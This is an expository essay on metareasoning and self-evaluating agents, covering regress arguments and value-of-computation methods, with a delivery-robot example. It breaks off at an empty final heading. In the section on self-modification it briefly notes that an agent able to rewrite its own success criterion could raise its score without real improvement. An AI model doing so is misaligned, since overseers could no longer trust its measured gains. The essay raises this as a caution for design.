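# Self-evaluating agents: how a system can assess its own reflection on how it decides

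## What does it mean for an agent to check its own reflection?

A self-evaluating agent examines how it makes decisions, changes how it makes them, and then judges whether the change was an improvement. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software. Psychologists who study this capacity in people call it metacognition. Computer scientists who build it into machines call it metareasoning, which means deciding which computations to perform and when to stop computing and act. Philosophers study it within the theory of bounded rationality, which concerns how someone with limited time and thinking ability should make decisions.

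All of this work faces the same difficulty because an agent has to use its own thinking to judge a change to that thinking. If its thinking was doubtful enough to need a change, its judgement of the change may be doubtful too, and checking that judgement would require more thinking.

### A robot that plans for too long

A delivery robot, for example, makes twenty trips a day in a city and searches its map for a good route before each one. A longer search tends to find a shorter route, but it also delays the parcels. After some weeks, the robot finds from its log that it typically searches for forty seconds but nearly always drives the route it had found after ten. It cuts the search to ten seconds and must then judge whether the cut helped.

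In *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, Boddy and Dean (1989) imagined a robot courier in Manhattan that had to choose both the order of its stops and the path between them. They scored it by the time it needed to complete all its deliveries. In their simulated grid, where obstacles filled a fifth of the squares, planned paths were on average only 7 per cent longer than the grid distance. A courier that set off without a plan and worked its way around obstacles took about three times as long as the distance alone required. But Boddy and Dean noted that planning "may hurt more than it helps" if the robot delays too long. Planning is worth the time if it keeps the courier out of the Lincoln Tunnel at rush hour, but may hardly be worth it for a trip straight down Fifth Avenue.

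Suppose that the delivery robot's daily round took 180 minutes on average before the change and takes 172 minutes after it. The shorter search saves ten minutes a day, but slightly worse routes add two. Late parcels have also risen from 1% to 3%, because ten seconds is too short a search on days when a bridge is closed. Whether the change is a success depends on whether it is judged by average time or by punctuality.

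Even the eight minutes may be due to lighter traffic in the second period, and the robot has no record of how that period would have gone with the longer search. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) identifies this as a general obstacle, because assessing a decision about how to think often requires knowing whether the agent passed over a better one. Averages can also hide what a change has made worse. For agents that revise themselves after a failure, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) calls for three separate records of each revision: whether it repaired the failure that prompted it, how often it repaired other failures, and how many correct answers it lost, which is where the robot's late parcels belong.

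### The basic terms

The robot's reasoning about which streets to take belongs to the **object level**, where an agent reasons about what to do in the world. Its reasoning about how long to search belongs to the **meta-level**, where the agent reasons about its own object-level reasoning. **Reflection** is any process in which an agent examines how it decides and can change that as a result. A log that the robot writes but never uses is therefore not part of reflection. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) also requires a design that separates reflection from decision making and action. Whatever process proposes an action, another process can then put what-if questions to a model of the agent and block the proposal if necessary.

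A **policy** is the rule that maps an agent's situation and memory to its next action. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) defines the object-level policy as a function π : S → A from possible states to possible actions. Its meta-level policy has the same form but takes a pair (s, χ) as input, where s is the agent's situation in the world and χ is the internal condition of its planner, including everything the planner has worked out so far. The meta-level policy chooses either to run the planner for another short interval, with chosen settings, or to carry out the next step of the best plan found. "Search for forty seconds, then drive" is a crude but common kind of meta-level policy, since designers usually fix the planning time in advance.

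**Self-modification** is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own decision process, rather than to its momentary state. A robot modifies itself when it changes one of its settings from forty to ten, but not when it stops searching early because its rule says to do so when the battery is low. The **evaluation criterion** is the standard by which the robot keeps or rejects such a change, in this case the average time per round.

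### Rule, mechanism and criterion

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) separates three things that the sentence "the robot improved itself" combines: the rule that changes, the mechanism that changes it, and the criterion for keeping the change. Here the rule is the limit on search time, the mechanism is the routine that reads the log and rewrites the limit, and the criterion is average time per round.

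The robot's search limit, mechanism and criterion can each change while the others stay the same. If the robot starts to review its log every week instead of every month, it has changed the mechanism, but the search limit can stay at ten seconds. If it starts to count late parcels instead of minutes, it has changed the criterion. It still drives the same way that afternoon, but the ten-second search, which met the old criterion, fails the new one.

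The three also fail in different ways. A bad rule tends to produce slow rounds, and a bad mechanism produces one rejected change after another, so the robot can find both problems in its records. A bad criterion may not show up in the records, because the robot uses that same criterion to sort them into successes and failures.

Whether a change counts as *self*-modification depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If an engineer types in the new limit, someone has modified the robot from outside. If the routine that sets the limit runs on a server at the depot, the answer depends on whether the server counts as part of the robot. The boundary also matters for the criterion, because a routine that can rewrite both the search limit and the definition of a late parcel can raise the robot's score without improving any deliveries. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*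 similarly recommends keeping the protocol for giving answers out of reach of whatever edits the agent, so that measured gains and losses reflect performance on the task.

### Monitoring upwards, control downwards

The usual picture of these levels comes from psychology. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, took the terms "object-level" and "meta-level" from the mathematician Hilbert and the philosopher Carnap and applied them to people trying to learn and remember. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the object level and uses it to update its model of that level. In control, the meta-level changes either the state of the object-level process or the process itself. Only the meta-level has a model of the other level. In the robot, the log of search times goes up to the meta-level and the search limit comes down to the route planner, which has no information about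 the routine that sets the limit.

Cox and Raja (2011), in *Metareasoning*, place a ground level beneath these two, where the agent perceives its environment and acts on it. They say the most basic meta-level decision is whether to act now or keep reasoning. That decision depends on the value of computation, which is the expected gain in decision quality from computing further, weighed against the time and resources it uses. They also caution that meta-level control can interfere with performance at the ground level. For example, a delivery robot that stays at the depot to study its log delays its deliveries.

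Monitoring can be badly wrong even when control works as it should. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people studied each item on a list at their own pace, with instructions to continue until they were sure they would recall it with complete accuracy. On the test, they recalled 49 per cent. If they followed the instructions and stopped once they felt sure, the error was in their monitoring, because they felt sure too soon.

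An obvious remedy is to add a third level. In the robot, this would be a process that records how well past adjustments to the search limit have held up and alters the routine that made them. It would receive information about the meta-level and control it. Nelson and Narens remark that their scheme extends to more than two levels, though they didn't need more themselves. The scheme doesn't make any level the last, and the third level's records and its way of interpreting them can be as faulty as those below.

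### Two regresses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to or generates the next. Self-evaluation produces two such series, which are easy to confuse.

In the **regress of procedures**, an agent needs a further method to choose each method of deciding. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes it as a series of decision problems. In D0, a robot chooses among routes. But it must also choose how to search for a route, so a fuller description of its problem, D1, includes the ways of searching. D2 adds the ways of choosing a search method, and D3 adds the ways of choosing among those. Each description improves on the previous one just as D1 improves on D0, so someone who accepts D1 has no obvious reason to reject D2. The regress concerns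 how a method is selected. It would arise even if every method worked flawlessly, because the robot would still have to choose one before setting off.

The **regress of checking** is the series in which each check on a change needs a further check to show that it can be trusted. The ten-second search passed a test of average time, but the robot's clock may drift, the weeks it compared may have differed, or the average may be the wrong thing to measure. The robot could compare its figures with customers' complaints, but then it would need a reason to trust the complaints. Epistemology has a similar problem, the regress of reasons, in which each reason for a belief seems to need another. *Infinitism and epistemic normativity* (Podlaskowski and Smith, 2009) discusses the philosopher Klein's view that a belief is provisionally justified when there is an infinite, non-repeating chain of reasons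 for it; foundationalists hold that the chain must end. Klein's option seems unavailable to the robot, because a check provides no support until the robot has run it, and the robot can't run infinitely many.

An agent caught in the regress of procedures never acts, whereas one caught in the regress of checking can act but has no good reason to be confident that its changes are improvements.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many self-improving programs rely on a fixed component to make improvements, so the rest of the program can improve only within the limits of that component's design. Adding another component to improve the first "merely shifts the issue upward", the paper argues, and leads to an infinite regress of levels. The researchers instead put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into one program and let the modifying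 part rewrite itself, so no higher level is needed to change the method of improvement. In their main experiments, however, they kept fixed the procedures for scoring new versions and for choosing which ones to build on. The program could revise how it looked for improvements, but it had no way to check whether the scores measured the right thing.

In the reverse case, the depot times every round with an accurate clock, and everyone agrees that this time is all that matters. The robot then has a check that nobody disputes, but it still has to decide which changes to try, how to generate candidates, and how much of the day to spend searching for them.

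### Why "just stop somewhere" is not yet an answer

Some infinite regresses are harmless. Every natural number has a successor, and few people find that worrying. The robot's regress is different because each level uses time and battery charge. An endless series of *descriptions* of its decision problem would do it no harm, but it cannot carry out an endless series of computations before its first delivery, so it must stop at some level, as every real agent does.

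That observation leaves the problem unsolved. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, grants that people in daily life stop at some finite point, and says the task is to explain what would make it rational to stop. One robot might stop after a single level of reflection because its designer tossed a coin, and another because its designer had learned from long experience that a second level almost never changes the outcome. Although the two robots behave identically, only the second has a reason for stopping there.

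The natural reason to stop at a given level is the effort of going higher. Thorstad points out that each higher problem takes much more effort to solve than the one below, while the benefit of the added complexity soon dwindles. This is surely right as a general tendency, but "the next level is not worth it" is an estimate about a particular agent in a particular situation. If the agent made the estimate, it used some method, and that method needs support like any other. If the designer made it, the agent is relying on a judgement that may be perfectly good but that the agent has not checked. Thorstad accordingly holds that a solution must specify which decision problem the agent faces, show that a rational action exists in it, at least in typical cases, and make it plausible that agents with limited powers really do face that problem. The bare instruction "stop at D1" meets at most the first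 of these requirements.

### What to ask of any proposal

Anyone who proposes a self-evaluating agent therefore has to state what stays fixed when the agent evaluates itself. To compare the ten-second search with the forty-second one, the robot has to use the same measure for both periods, and its designers have to justify that measure. They also have to state when the agent reflects. If the robot reviews its decisions after every trip, it catches a bad change quickly but has little data to go on. A monthly review gives it more data but leaves the bad change in place for weeks.

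Reflection also uses resources that the task needs. Budd and colleagues give the minimum condition that metareasoning should take less effort than it saves. The robot's shorter search saves eight minutes a day, so a daily log review that takes ten minutes of working time would leave it worse off than no review.

Under the proposal, a robot that reviews its average time once a month still leaves some things unchecked, including the accuracy of the clock, the routine that reads the log, the choice of a month as the interval, and the decision to count minutes and ignore late parcels.

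## Does deciding how to decide go on for ever?

### A bet on a digit of pi

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, then takes the action with the highest expected value. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to found this theory, described a problem with it in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He imagined someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of pi, which this person knows. The person would therefore have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

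Suppose that a correct guess wins $10 and that computing the digit costs $30 in computer time. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth $1 on average. Computing the digit first guarantees the $10 but loses $20 overall. Guessing is better, yet the theory doesn't allow the guesser to give the digit 7 a probability of one in ten, because the answer is a matter of arithmetic and its probability must be one or zero. The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Ian Hacking offered replies, and Hacking called the problem "entirely general", since it arises for any conclusion that a person could work out but has not.

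Adding "compute the digit" to the list of options, along with the effort it takes, leads back to the same kind of problem. The person may not know how much effort it takes or which of several algorithms is fastest, and finding out takes more computing. The revised theory therefore requires the person to make the best choice among ways of computing. Economists ran into this regress in their accounts of how firms decide, and the economist Sidney Winter had stated it in print by 1975.

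### From actions to procedures

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, credits Winter with an early statement of the regress and presents it as a problem for anyone who models limited rationality. Economists can write down how a limited agent behaves, but then the model looks arbitrary. If they instead derive its behaviour from an optimum, they have to say what it optimises. If the agent always finds the best action, its rationality isn't limited. If it settles for a worse action because finding the best one takes too much effort, it seems to need an optimal procedure for settling, and it is odd to assume that an agent that chooses actions imperfectly would choose procedures perfectly.

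In one of Lipman's examples, the agent receives $100 if it picks 0. If it picks 1, it receives nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if the number is not prime. The agent can understand this rule without knowing what picking 1 would pay. If it thinks both cases are equally likely, each action is worth $100 on average. Testing the number first would give it $100 half the time and $200 the other half, or $150 on average, so a test is worth up to $50.

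As with the robot's routes, the decision problems form a series. D0 contains just the two actions, and D1 adds the options of running the test on a calculator or using an approximation. The agent may not know how long the test takes or whether its calculator can handle 500 digits, so D2 adds options such as buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language. Each larger problem adds new options and new doubts about them.

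To represent such doubts, Lipman lets the agent treat some logically impossible states of the world as possible. The number either is or is not prime, but the agent considers both, and computing means discovering that one of them was inconsistent. He also assumes that the agent always takes the option that looks best to it. He argues that only pure whim could explain why an agent would think one option best and take another, and that nobody can predict behaviour that rests on pure whim. All the limits on the agent's rationality are then limits in how things look to it. A complete model has to describe how every option looks to the agent, including every option for finding out more.

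### A set that already contains its own improvements

Lipman can now restate the regress as a question about sets. Take any set of options O. Let U(O) stand for the agent's uncertainty about those options, and let D(U(O)) be the set of all procedures with which it could reduce that uncertainty, including the "procedure" of simply acting. Lipman looks for a set that satisfies

O = D(U(O)).

Such a set is a fixed point. Enlarging it in the same way again adds nothing, because every way of thinking further about the options is already one of the options. A fixed point is easy to achieve for an agent that has no doubts or cannot compute. The interesting case is an agent that has doubts and can do something about them.

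In this model, a computation takes in the state of the world and returns a "word" from some language, such as a string of 0s and 1s. A procedure begins with either an action or a computation. If it begins with a computation, it specifies an action or another computation for each possible result, so it branches like a tree. Each sequence of computations and results is a history. Every history is finite, but Lipman permits procedures that go on computing without ever acting.

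Lipman needs few assumptions about how things look to the agent. The main one, consistency, is that the agent's view of the old options stays the same when the modeller adds new ones. But he has to restrict what counts as a computation. If every function from states to words counted, there would be at least one computation for each subset of the states. Because a set always has more subsets than members, the options would then outnumber the states that describe the agent's doubts, however many states the modeller added. Lipman therefore caps the number of separate aspects of its uncertainty that the agent can learn about in a single computation, although the cap may be a very large infinite number.

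### Why ordinary counting falls short

In general, collecting everything from the levels D0, D1, D2 and so on into one set, Dω, does not give a fixed point because some procedures are missing from Dω, although this is the natural way to look for one. Here ω (omega) is the first number after all the ordinary counting numbers.

Lipman constructs a procedure that is not in Dω. It starts with a computation about the original actions, followed by one that draws on the agent's doubts about procedures, then one that draws on its doubts about ways of choosing procedures, and so on up through the levels. This is a legitimate procedure once all the levels are in view. But everything in Dω first appeared at some finite level, and this procedure appeared at none of them because it uses them all. At each finite level the agent has options for learning about the levels below, but never one that concerns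 the whole series.

Lipman also gives a version of the example that needs only two steps, which answers the objection that the procedure never finishes. The first computation has infinitely many possible results, say any whole number, and on result *n* the agent runs a computation that draws on level *n*. Each run ends quickly, but the procedure as a whole reaches every level and is still missing from Dω.

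The gap closes under three assumptions taken together:

- each computation has only finitely many possible results;
- each procedure has a maximum number of steps;
- each computation draws on finitely many levels of uncertainty.

A procedure then has finitely many branches and uses finitely many levels, so one of those levels is the highest, and the procedure appears at the next level of the ordinary series. Lipman is reluctant to assume all this in general. A maximum number of steps is a reasonable assumption for an agent that has a deadline and needs some minimum time for each computation, but an agent without a deadline typically has time for another step. The delivery robot has a fixed memory and a departure time, so it arguably meets all three conditions, and the countable series would be enough for such a machine. Lipman also considers assuming that the agent's doubts end after a few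 levels, but rejects this as far too strong because the agent's limited rationality consists of those doubts.

### Going on past the end

Without these restrictions, Lipman continues the series beyond ω. Transfinite ordinals number these steps, continuing after the counting numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The modeller adds the procedures that Dω lacked, represents the agent's doubts about them, adds the procedures for reducing those doubts, and combines everything again at each later limit.

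The construction that gave a procedure missing from Dω does not work at every limit. It worked there because a countable sequence of computations could use levels that rise all the way to the limit. Some later limits, such as the first uncountable ordinal, are too high for any countable sequence of earlier levels to reach. If the language has countably many words and each computation draws on finitely many levels, a procedure has only countably many histories. All its computations then lie below some level short of such a limit, so the set at that limit already contains the procedure.

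The general proof uses the same idea. The cofinality of a limit is the length of the shortest climb to it. The series reaches a fixed point at any limit whose cofinality is greater than both the cap on a single computation and the number of histories a procedure can have. The language bounds the number of histories. If it has *k* words, a procedure has at most *k* histories after one computation, *k*² after two, and so on, and the total stays below a bound that does not depend on how high the series has gone. For any bound, some limit has a greater cofinality, so the series has a fixed point.

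### A regress in the model and a regress in the head

An agent that had to climb this hierarchy would never choose between 0 and 1. Lipman says explicitly that the agent does not have to climb it. The economist goes through the sequence to find a suitable description of the agent, and the length of the sequence does not affect what the agent does. The regress is therefore part of the economist's model, not the agent's reasoning, and takes none of the agent's time. Similarly, a physicist can use an infinite series to describe the flight of a ball, even though the ball computes nothing.

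This answers the charge of inconsistency. An economist can assume both that an agent has limited rationality and that it chooses the best of its options, provided that "best" means best as the agent sees them and that the options include every way of seeing them better. The result is much less useful as a guide for a limited agent. The proof is not constructive, so it gives no method for finding a particular agent's fixed point. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, though in practice they depend on how the problem is presented. Lipman imagines an agent with 45,000 strategies, the first of which is worse than the second whatever happens. The agent will probably notice this if the two are listed side by side, but may well miss it if the better one is in row 20,000.

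Another drawback of the model is that it ends with a choice based on first impressions. In Lipman's account, the agent can always choose without computing, and only the evaluation needed for a good choice is computationally demanding. At the fixed point, the agent therefore picks from an immense set of procedures without any computation. If a useless book of algorithms looks like the best buy, then buying it is optimal in the model's sense. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so even at the fixed point the agent has no guarantee about the procedure it chose.

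### When the best method keeps changing

The economists Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser published an analysis of the regress in 1988. Lipman came across it after finishing his paper and noted that its approach and conclusions differed greatly from his. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), Mongin adapted a simpler model from the 1988 analysis.

Mongin argues that an infinite regress does not by itself make a theory absurd. Game theorists, for example, assume that every player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. He is replying to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that intelligent action cannot always come from prior planning, because the planning would have to be intelligent too, and so would the planning of the planning. Mongin calls a regress harmless if the recommendation stops changing from some level onwards, and vicious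 if it never settles.

Mongin's example is a firm that has to choose its output for each possible wage. Suppose that, before counting the cost of calculation, the best output is 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. The programmers who do the calculation earn the same wage, and at the second level the firm subtracts their pay. He assumes that a rule with more distinct decisions costs more to run. When the wage is low, "always make 100" gives the same output as the two-part rule for less money, and when the wage is high, so does "always make 60". The firm therefore rejects the two-part rule at the second level.

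But the firm now needs to know the wage to decide which of the two simple rules to use. "Pick the first when the wage is low and the second when it is high" is again a two-part rule, and the second calculation left out its cost. At the third level, the firm includes that cost and rejects the rule for the same reason. The calculation at each level leaves out its own cost, so the regress never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage.

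If all the simple rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 or 60 units at every level of this example, and only the method keeps changing. Mongin measures convergence by the rule each level recommends, and regards a looser test based on the final decisions as conceivable but less plausible. A defender of optimisation might still call the changes in method harmless, since the firm's customers would never notice them. Mongin also grants that much depends on his assumptions. The same wage drives costs at every level of his model, and the regress would look quite different if it did not. He presents the result as an argument that optimising can be irrational, and says it falls short of an impossibility theorem.

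Mongin denies that the distinction between agent and modeller saves optimisation from the regress. An economist who objects that real people reason through only a few levels, and so optimise up to the third level and no further, has in effect described people who do not optimise. An economist who says that people optimise at all the higher levels without being aware of it has to specify the costs at those levels, and then the regress reappears in the economist's own theory. An agent can escape the regress more crudely, by optimising up to a fixed level and from there on always keeping whatever the level below recommends. This method settles at once, but Mongin concedes that it may be grossly inefficient, so settling does not prove that a method is good.

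The two economists reach different conclusions largely because they count computation differently. In Lipman's model, the agent's view of a procedure includes the computation it uses, and the final choice requires no more. In Mongin's, every choice requires computation that is only counted at the next level up. Lipman's proof that the list of options can be complete is compatible with Mongin's proof that the best method may keep changing as the levels go up.

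### Judging each level by its own standard

Thorstad doubts that such constructions describe the situation of real agents, since the decision problems look less and less like anything a person faces as they multiply into the transfinite. His larger complaint is about how philosophers and economists use the results. Many of them hold that an action is rational if it comes from rational deliberation, a view Thorstad calls the way of indirection and traces to the economist Herbert Simon. Combined with Lipman's result, this view implies that an action is rational if the best option in the final set leads to it. Combined with a convergence result, it implies that an action is rational if every level above some point leads to it. Thorstad classes Mongin's paper with the convergence approach, although its main finding is that convergence fails. The exception is a rule that returns the same action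 whatever the facts, and Thorstad observes that such a rule is usually irrational because it ignores evidence.

Thorstad tests the indirect view on a familiar puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They tend to take longer over this problem than over versions without the trap, and to feel less sure of their answer, which suggests that they monitor their own thinking reasonably well. Letting the quick answer through is not obviously a mistake either. Somebody who overrode every quick answer would avoid such slips but spend far too much effort on careful calculation, so it is sensible to let some errors pass. Thorstad wants to say that these people manage their thinking rationally and still reason badly to a bad conclusion. But the indirect view implies that if they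 manage their thinking rationally, their reasoning and belief must be rational too.

A different response is to lower the standard. The philosopher Michael Slote defended the view that an act is right if its results are good enough, and Jon Elster proposed ending the regress by deciding, at some level, to stop deliberating and take a satisfactory option. Thorstad objects that this permits too much. In Slote's own example, a home-seller asks a satisfactory price although a higher one would bring no delay or added risk. Thorstad sees no good reason for her to turn down the extra money. He also doubts that the lower standard stops the regress. An agent that stops deliberating may not choose a satisfactory option. If it searches for one, it needs a threshold for what is satisfactory, an order in which to look, and a rule for adjusting the threshold as it learns. It can deliberate about each of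 these, and then about how to deliberate about them.

Thorstad's own proposal is to keep the demanding standard and apply it to each level separately. A hotel booking is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and the same test applies to ways of choosing hotels. The effort of searching counts against the way of choosing but not against the booking, so the two verdicts can differ. For the delivery robot, a ten-second search may be the best policy even though it leads the robot to mistakenly choose a poor route on the day a bridge is closed.

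On this account, the agent faces several ordinary problems rather than a single all-inclusive one. These are the problems in which it has options it can act on, and Thorstad suspects that for people they make up only the first few levels. Each can have its own solution without a fixed point that covers them all. The solution to some may be to do nothing, as when twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. The agent also doesn't need an elaborate picture of its own mind. Thorstad reports an increasingly popular view that people choose how to think largely by attending to feelings that arise while they think.

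The separation works well for someone assessing the agent from outside, but it helps the agent itself less. A robot deciding how long to search learns only that it should search in the way with the highest expected utility, which repeats Savage's demand one level up. Thorstad can answer that he has given a standard for correct choices, not a procedure for making them, so a robot with a simple habit may meet the standard without calculating anything. That is true, and it ends the regress of procedures. But such a robot can be right without being able to tell that it is, so the regress of checking remains.

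The number of decisions an agent faces also depends on what it can change. People may have little control beyond the first few levels of deciding how to decide. In a program, the designers determine what can be changed. A robot, for example, faces a decision about whether to rewrite its own review routine only if it is able to rewrite it.

### What makes it rational to stop

Smith (1991) asks in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* whether there is a regress problem at all. One reason to doubt it is that people never chose most of the procedures they use. A driver brakes at a red light without first comparing ways to decide whether to brake. If an agent can follow a procedure it never selected, the series of choices about how to decide need not begin.

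This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could ever act, but it does not show that the agent acts well. Habits can be bad, and once an agent can replace a habit, keeping it is a choice that needs a reason like any other. This applies to much of what an agent does if it can modify itself.

Lin asks what that reason is and holds that an agent can justifiably stop deliberating after finitely many steps. The agent is entitled to stop once further deliberation about how to decide is no longer obviously better than the acts already open to it. It does not have to prove that stopping is best, so it does not need a complete set of options or a survey of higher levels. The robot can set off when nothing it knows makes another round of thought clearly preferable to driving.

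The rule's weak point is the word "obviously". A robot that has never recorded what longer searches gain would never find another search obviously better, so the rule would let it stop at once. A robot with careful records might see that it ought to go on. The less an agent knows about its own thinking, the sooner it may stop. To avoid this, the agent needs to estimate how much another step of thought would improve its decision, and making that estimate must take less effort than the step itself.

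## What is one more step of thought worth?

One way to make that estimate is to treat a step of thought as an action that uses resources and has an expected benefit, and to compare it with acting at once. Hacking and Good both moved toward this approach in response to Savage's puzzle about the digit of pi.

### Rounding off the cost of planning

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012), first published alongside Savage's article in 1967, discusses programmers who use the Monte Carlo method, estimating a number from random samples because a computer would take a very long time to calculate it exactly. Choosing the method may take ten minutes with a pencil, while the computation takes hours. Hacking thought that an agent could account for the effort of thinking at as many levels as it liked, provided it ignored the effort of the very last decision about how to think.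 That effort "gets rounded off", he wrote, because anyone who works with such estimates rounds them to one or two per cent anyway.

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, accepts this for the programmer, who does a little planning before hours of computation. But he asks how an agent can know in other cases that planning takes negligible effort. He models a scientist who must report whether a road will be icy. She can report at once, run a simulation, attempt an exact calculation that may never finish, or first spend an hour finding out whether the exact calculation is feasible. With the payoffs and computation penalties that Icard assumes, the best plan begins with that hour, even though she learns nothing about the ice from it. If the penalty for computation were much larger, she should report ice immediately.

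### Probabilities that change through thought alone

In the standard theory, people change their probabilities when they receive new evidence. I. J. Good also let people change them by thinking, and called such probabilities dynamic. The person betting on pi can then give the digit 7 a probability of one in ten before computing it and a probability of one or zero afterwards. Icard's example is a driver choosing between two highways. She may already know enough to predict the traffic on each, but this knowledge doesn't affect her choice until she thinks about it.

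Statisticians had developed a theory for experiments that Good could now apply to thought. The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if you learn something first, and an experiment is worth running if that value exceeds its cost. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) credit J. E. Matheson with applying the idea to computation in 1968. That same year, Good independently proposed using it to control the search in a chess program.

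One more step of thought is useful because the agent can act on the result. Suppose an agent values a risky option at 0.5, a safe option pays 0.5, and thinking will move its estimate of the risky option to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. If it takes the risky option when the estimate rises and the safe one when it falls, it gets 0.65 on average, 0.15 more than it would without thinking. Its current estimate should equal the average of the two possible later ones, as it does here, because an agent that expects its estimate to rise should raise it now. Icard notes that programs that learn such estimates from experience routinely violate this requirement, though they can still perform well if their designers choose the right features to learn from.

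### The value of computation

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for controlling programs. CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on cognitive science texts, gives the basic formula from their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991) as

V(S) = U([S]) − U(α).

S is a computation, such as another minute of route search, and α is the action that looks best before the agent runs S. U(α) is the expected utility of taking α immediately. [S] is the situation after the computation, and U([S]) is its expected utility, including the effect of the delay. If the agent acts as soon as S ends, U([S]) is the expected utility of whichever action then looks best. If it may keep thinking, U([S]) is the average utility over the ways its thinking could continue, weighted by their probabilities.

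To make the value of a computation easier to calculate, Russell and Wefald separate what an action is worth in itself from the loss due to the time spent choosing it. Ideally, this loss depends only on the computation and not on the action that follows. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until every computation has a negative value, and then takes the action that looks best.

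Suppose the delivery robot's best route so far takes an estimated 20 minutes and an alternative takes an estimated 22. One more minute of search will revise the alternative's estimate to either 16 or 28 minutes, with equal probability. The robot will switch and save four minutes if the estimate falls to 16, and will otherwise keep its route. The search therefore saves two minutes on average and takes one, so its net value is one minute. If the search could only revise the estimate to 21 or 23 minutes, the robot would keep its route either way and lose the minute it spent searching.

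Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, writes the expected benefit of a computation about a rival move in a game, before subtracting its cost, as an integral. If *m* is the value of the current best move, *x* is a possible new value for the rival, and *p(x)* is the probability density of that new value, then

expected benefit = ∫ p(x)(x − m) dx, taken over all x greater than m.

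The term x − m is the gain from switching. Values of *x* below *m* contribute nothing because the program would not switch.

Russell tested the approach in the board game Othello. His program evaluated positions one at a time and ignored any that could not affect its choice of move. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead, and both programs scored positions the same way. Against a search six moves deep, Russell's program won six games and lost two, while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are only weak evidence of playing strength, and Russell calls the results preliminary. The comparison also counts positions rather than running time, so it leaves out the computation spent choosing which positions to examine. Russell reduced that computation with approximations and precomputed tables.

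### Thinking as a series of choices

The value of a first computation often depends on what the agent does after it. Hay and colleagues therefore model a whole episode of thinking as a Markov decision process. In this standard model, an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

In their metalevel version, a state is the list of results that the agent's computations have returned so far, which determines its current beliefs. In each state, the agent can perform another computation at a cost of *c*, or it can stop. If it stops, it takes the action with the highest expected utility on its current beliefs. The value of a policy for thinking is therefore

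V = E[max μᵢ(S_N) − cN].

N is the number of computations the agent performs, and S_N is the state in which it stops. μᵢ(S_N) is the expected utility of action *i* given the results up to that point, and the maximum is the value for the best action. E is the average over all possible results of the computations.

Programs that played Go had instead borrowed their rules for choosing simulations from "bandit" problems, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines. The gambler avoids machines that look poor because each pull can lose real money, but simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A Go player must also stop simulating at some point and move. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program to choose its first simulated move by the value of information, and to stop once that value fell below a threshold, which they set by trying several.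 On a small board, with 10,000 simulations available per move, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games against the bandit-based version.

### How long an optimal agent thinks

Hay and colleagues prove a limit on the average amount of thinking. Perfect information means knowing exactly what each action would pay, and its value is the expected gain from choosing with that knowledge instead of on current beliefs. Under the optimal policy,

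expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ c.

The agent can always stop at once, so the optimal policy must do at least as well as that. However long the agent thinks, its final choice cannot on average be better than one made with perfect information. If the thinking itself used up more utility on average than perfect information would add, the agent would do better to stop at once.

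Suppose that a safe option gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one gives 1 or 0 with equal chance. Before any computation, each has an expected reward of 0.5. An agent with perfect information would take the risky option when it gives 1 and the safe option otherwise, for an average reward of 0.75, so perfect information is worth 0.25. If each computation reduces the reward by 0.01, the optimal policy performs at most 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25 computations on average. It may perform far fewer, such as only one if a single computation would reveal the outcome.

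The theorem limits only the average number of computations, but in some cases there is also a maximum for every run. Suppose that each computation simulates the risky option once, and that the agent initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. As results accumulate, each new one moves the estimate less. Hay and colleagues show that the optimal policy then never performs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 computations, where λ is the safe payoff and c is the amount subtracted from the payoff for each computation. If λ is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the maximum is 22.

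No such maximum exists if the agent knows that the success rate is either one third or two thirds. Each simulated success doubles the odds of the higher rate, and each failure halves them. If each simulation subtracts little enough from the agent's utility, the optimal policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. The results might keep cancelling out for any length of time, although long runs are exponentially unlikely and the probability of never stopping is zero. Lipman's model allowed procedures that compute for ever, but here a policy with an infinite expected number of computations could not be optimal, because the expected loss of utility from computing would be infinite.

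### Looking only one step ahead

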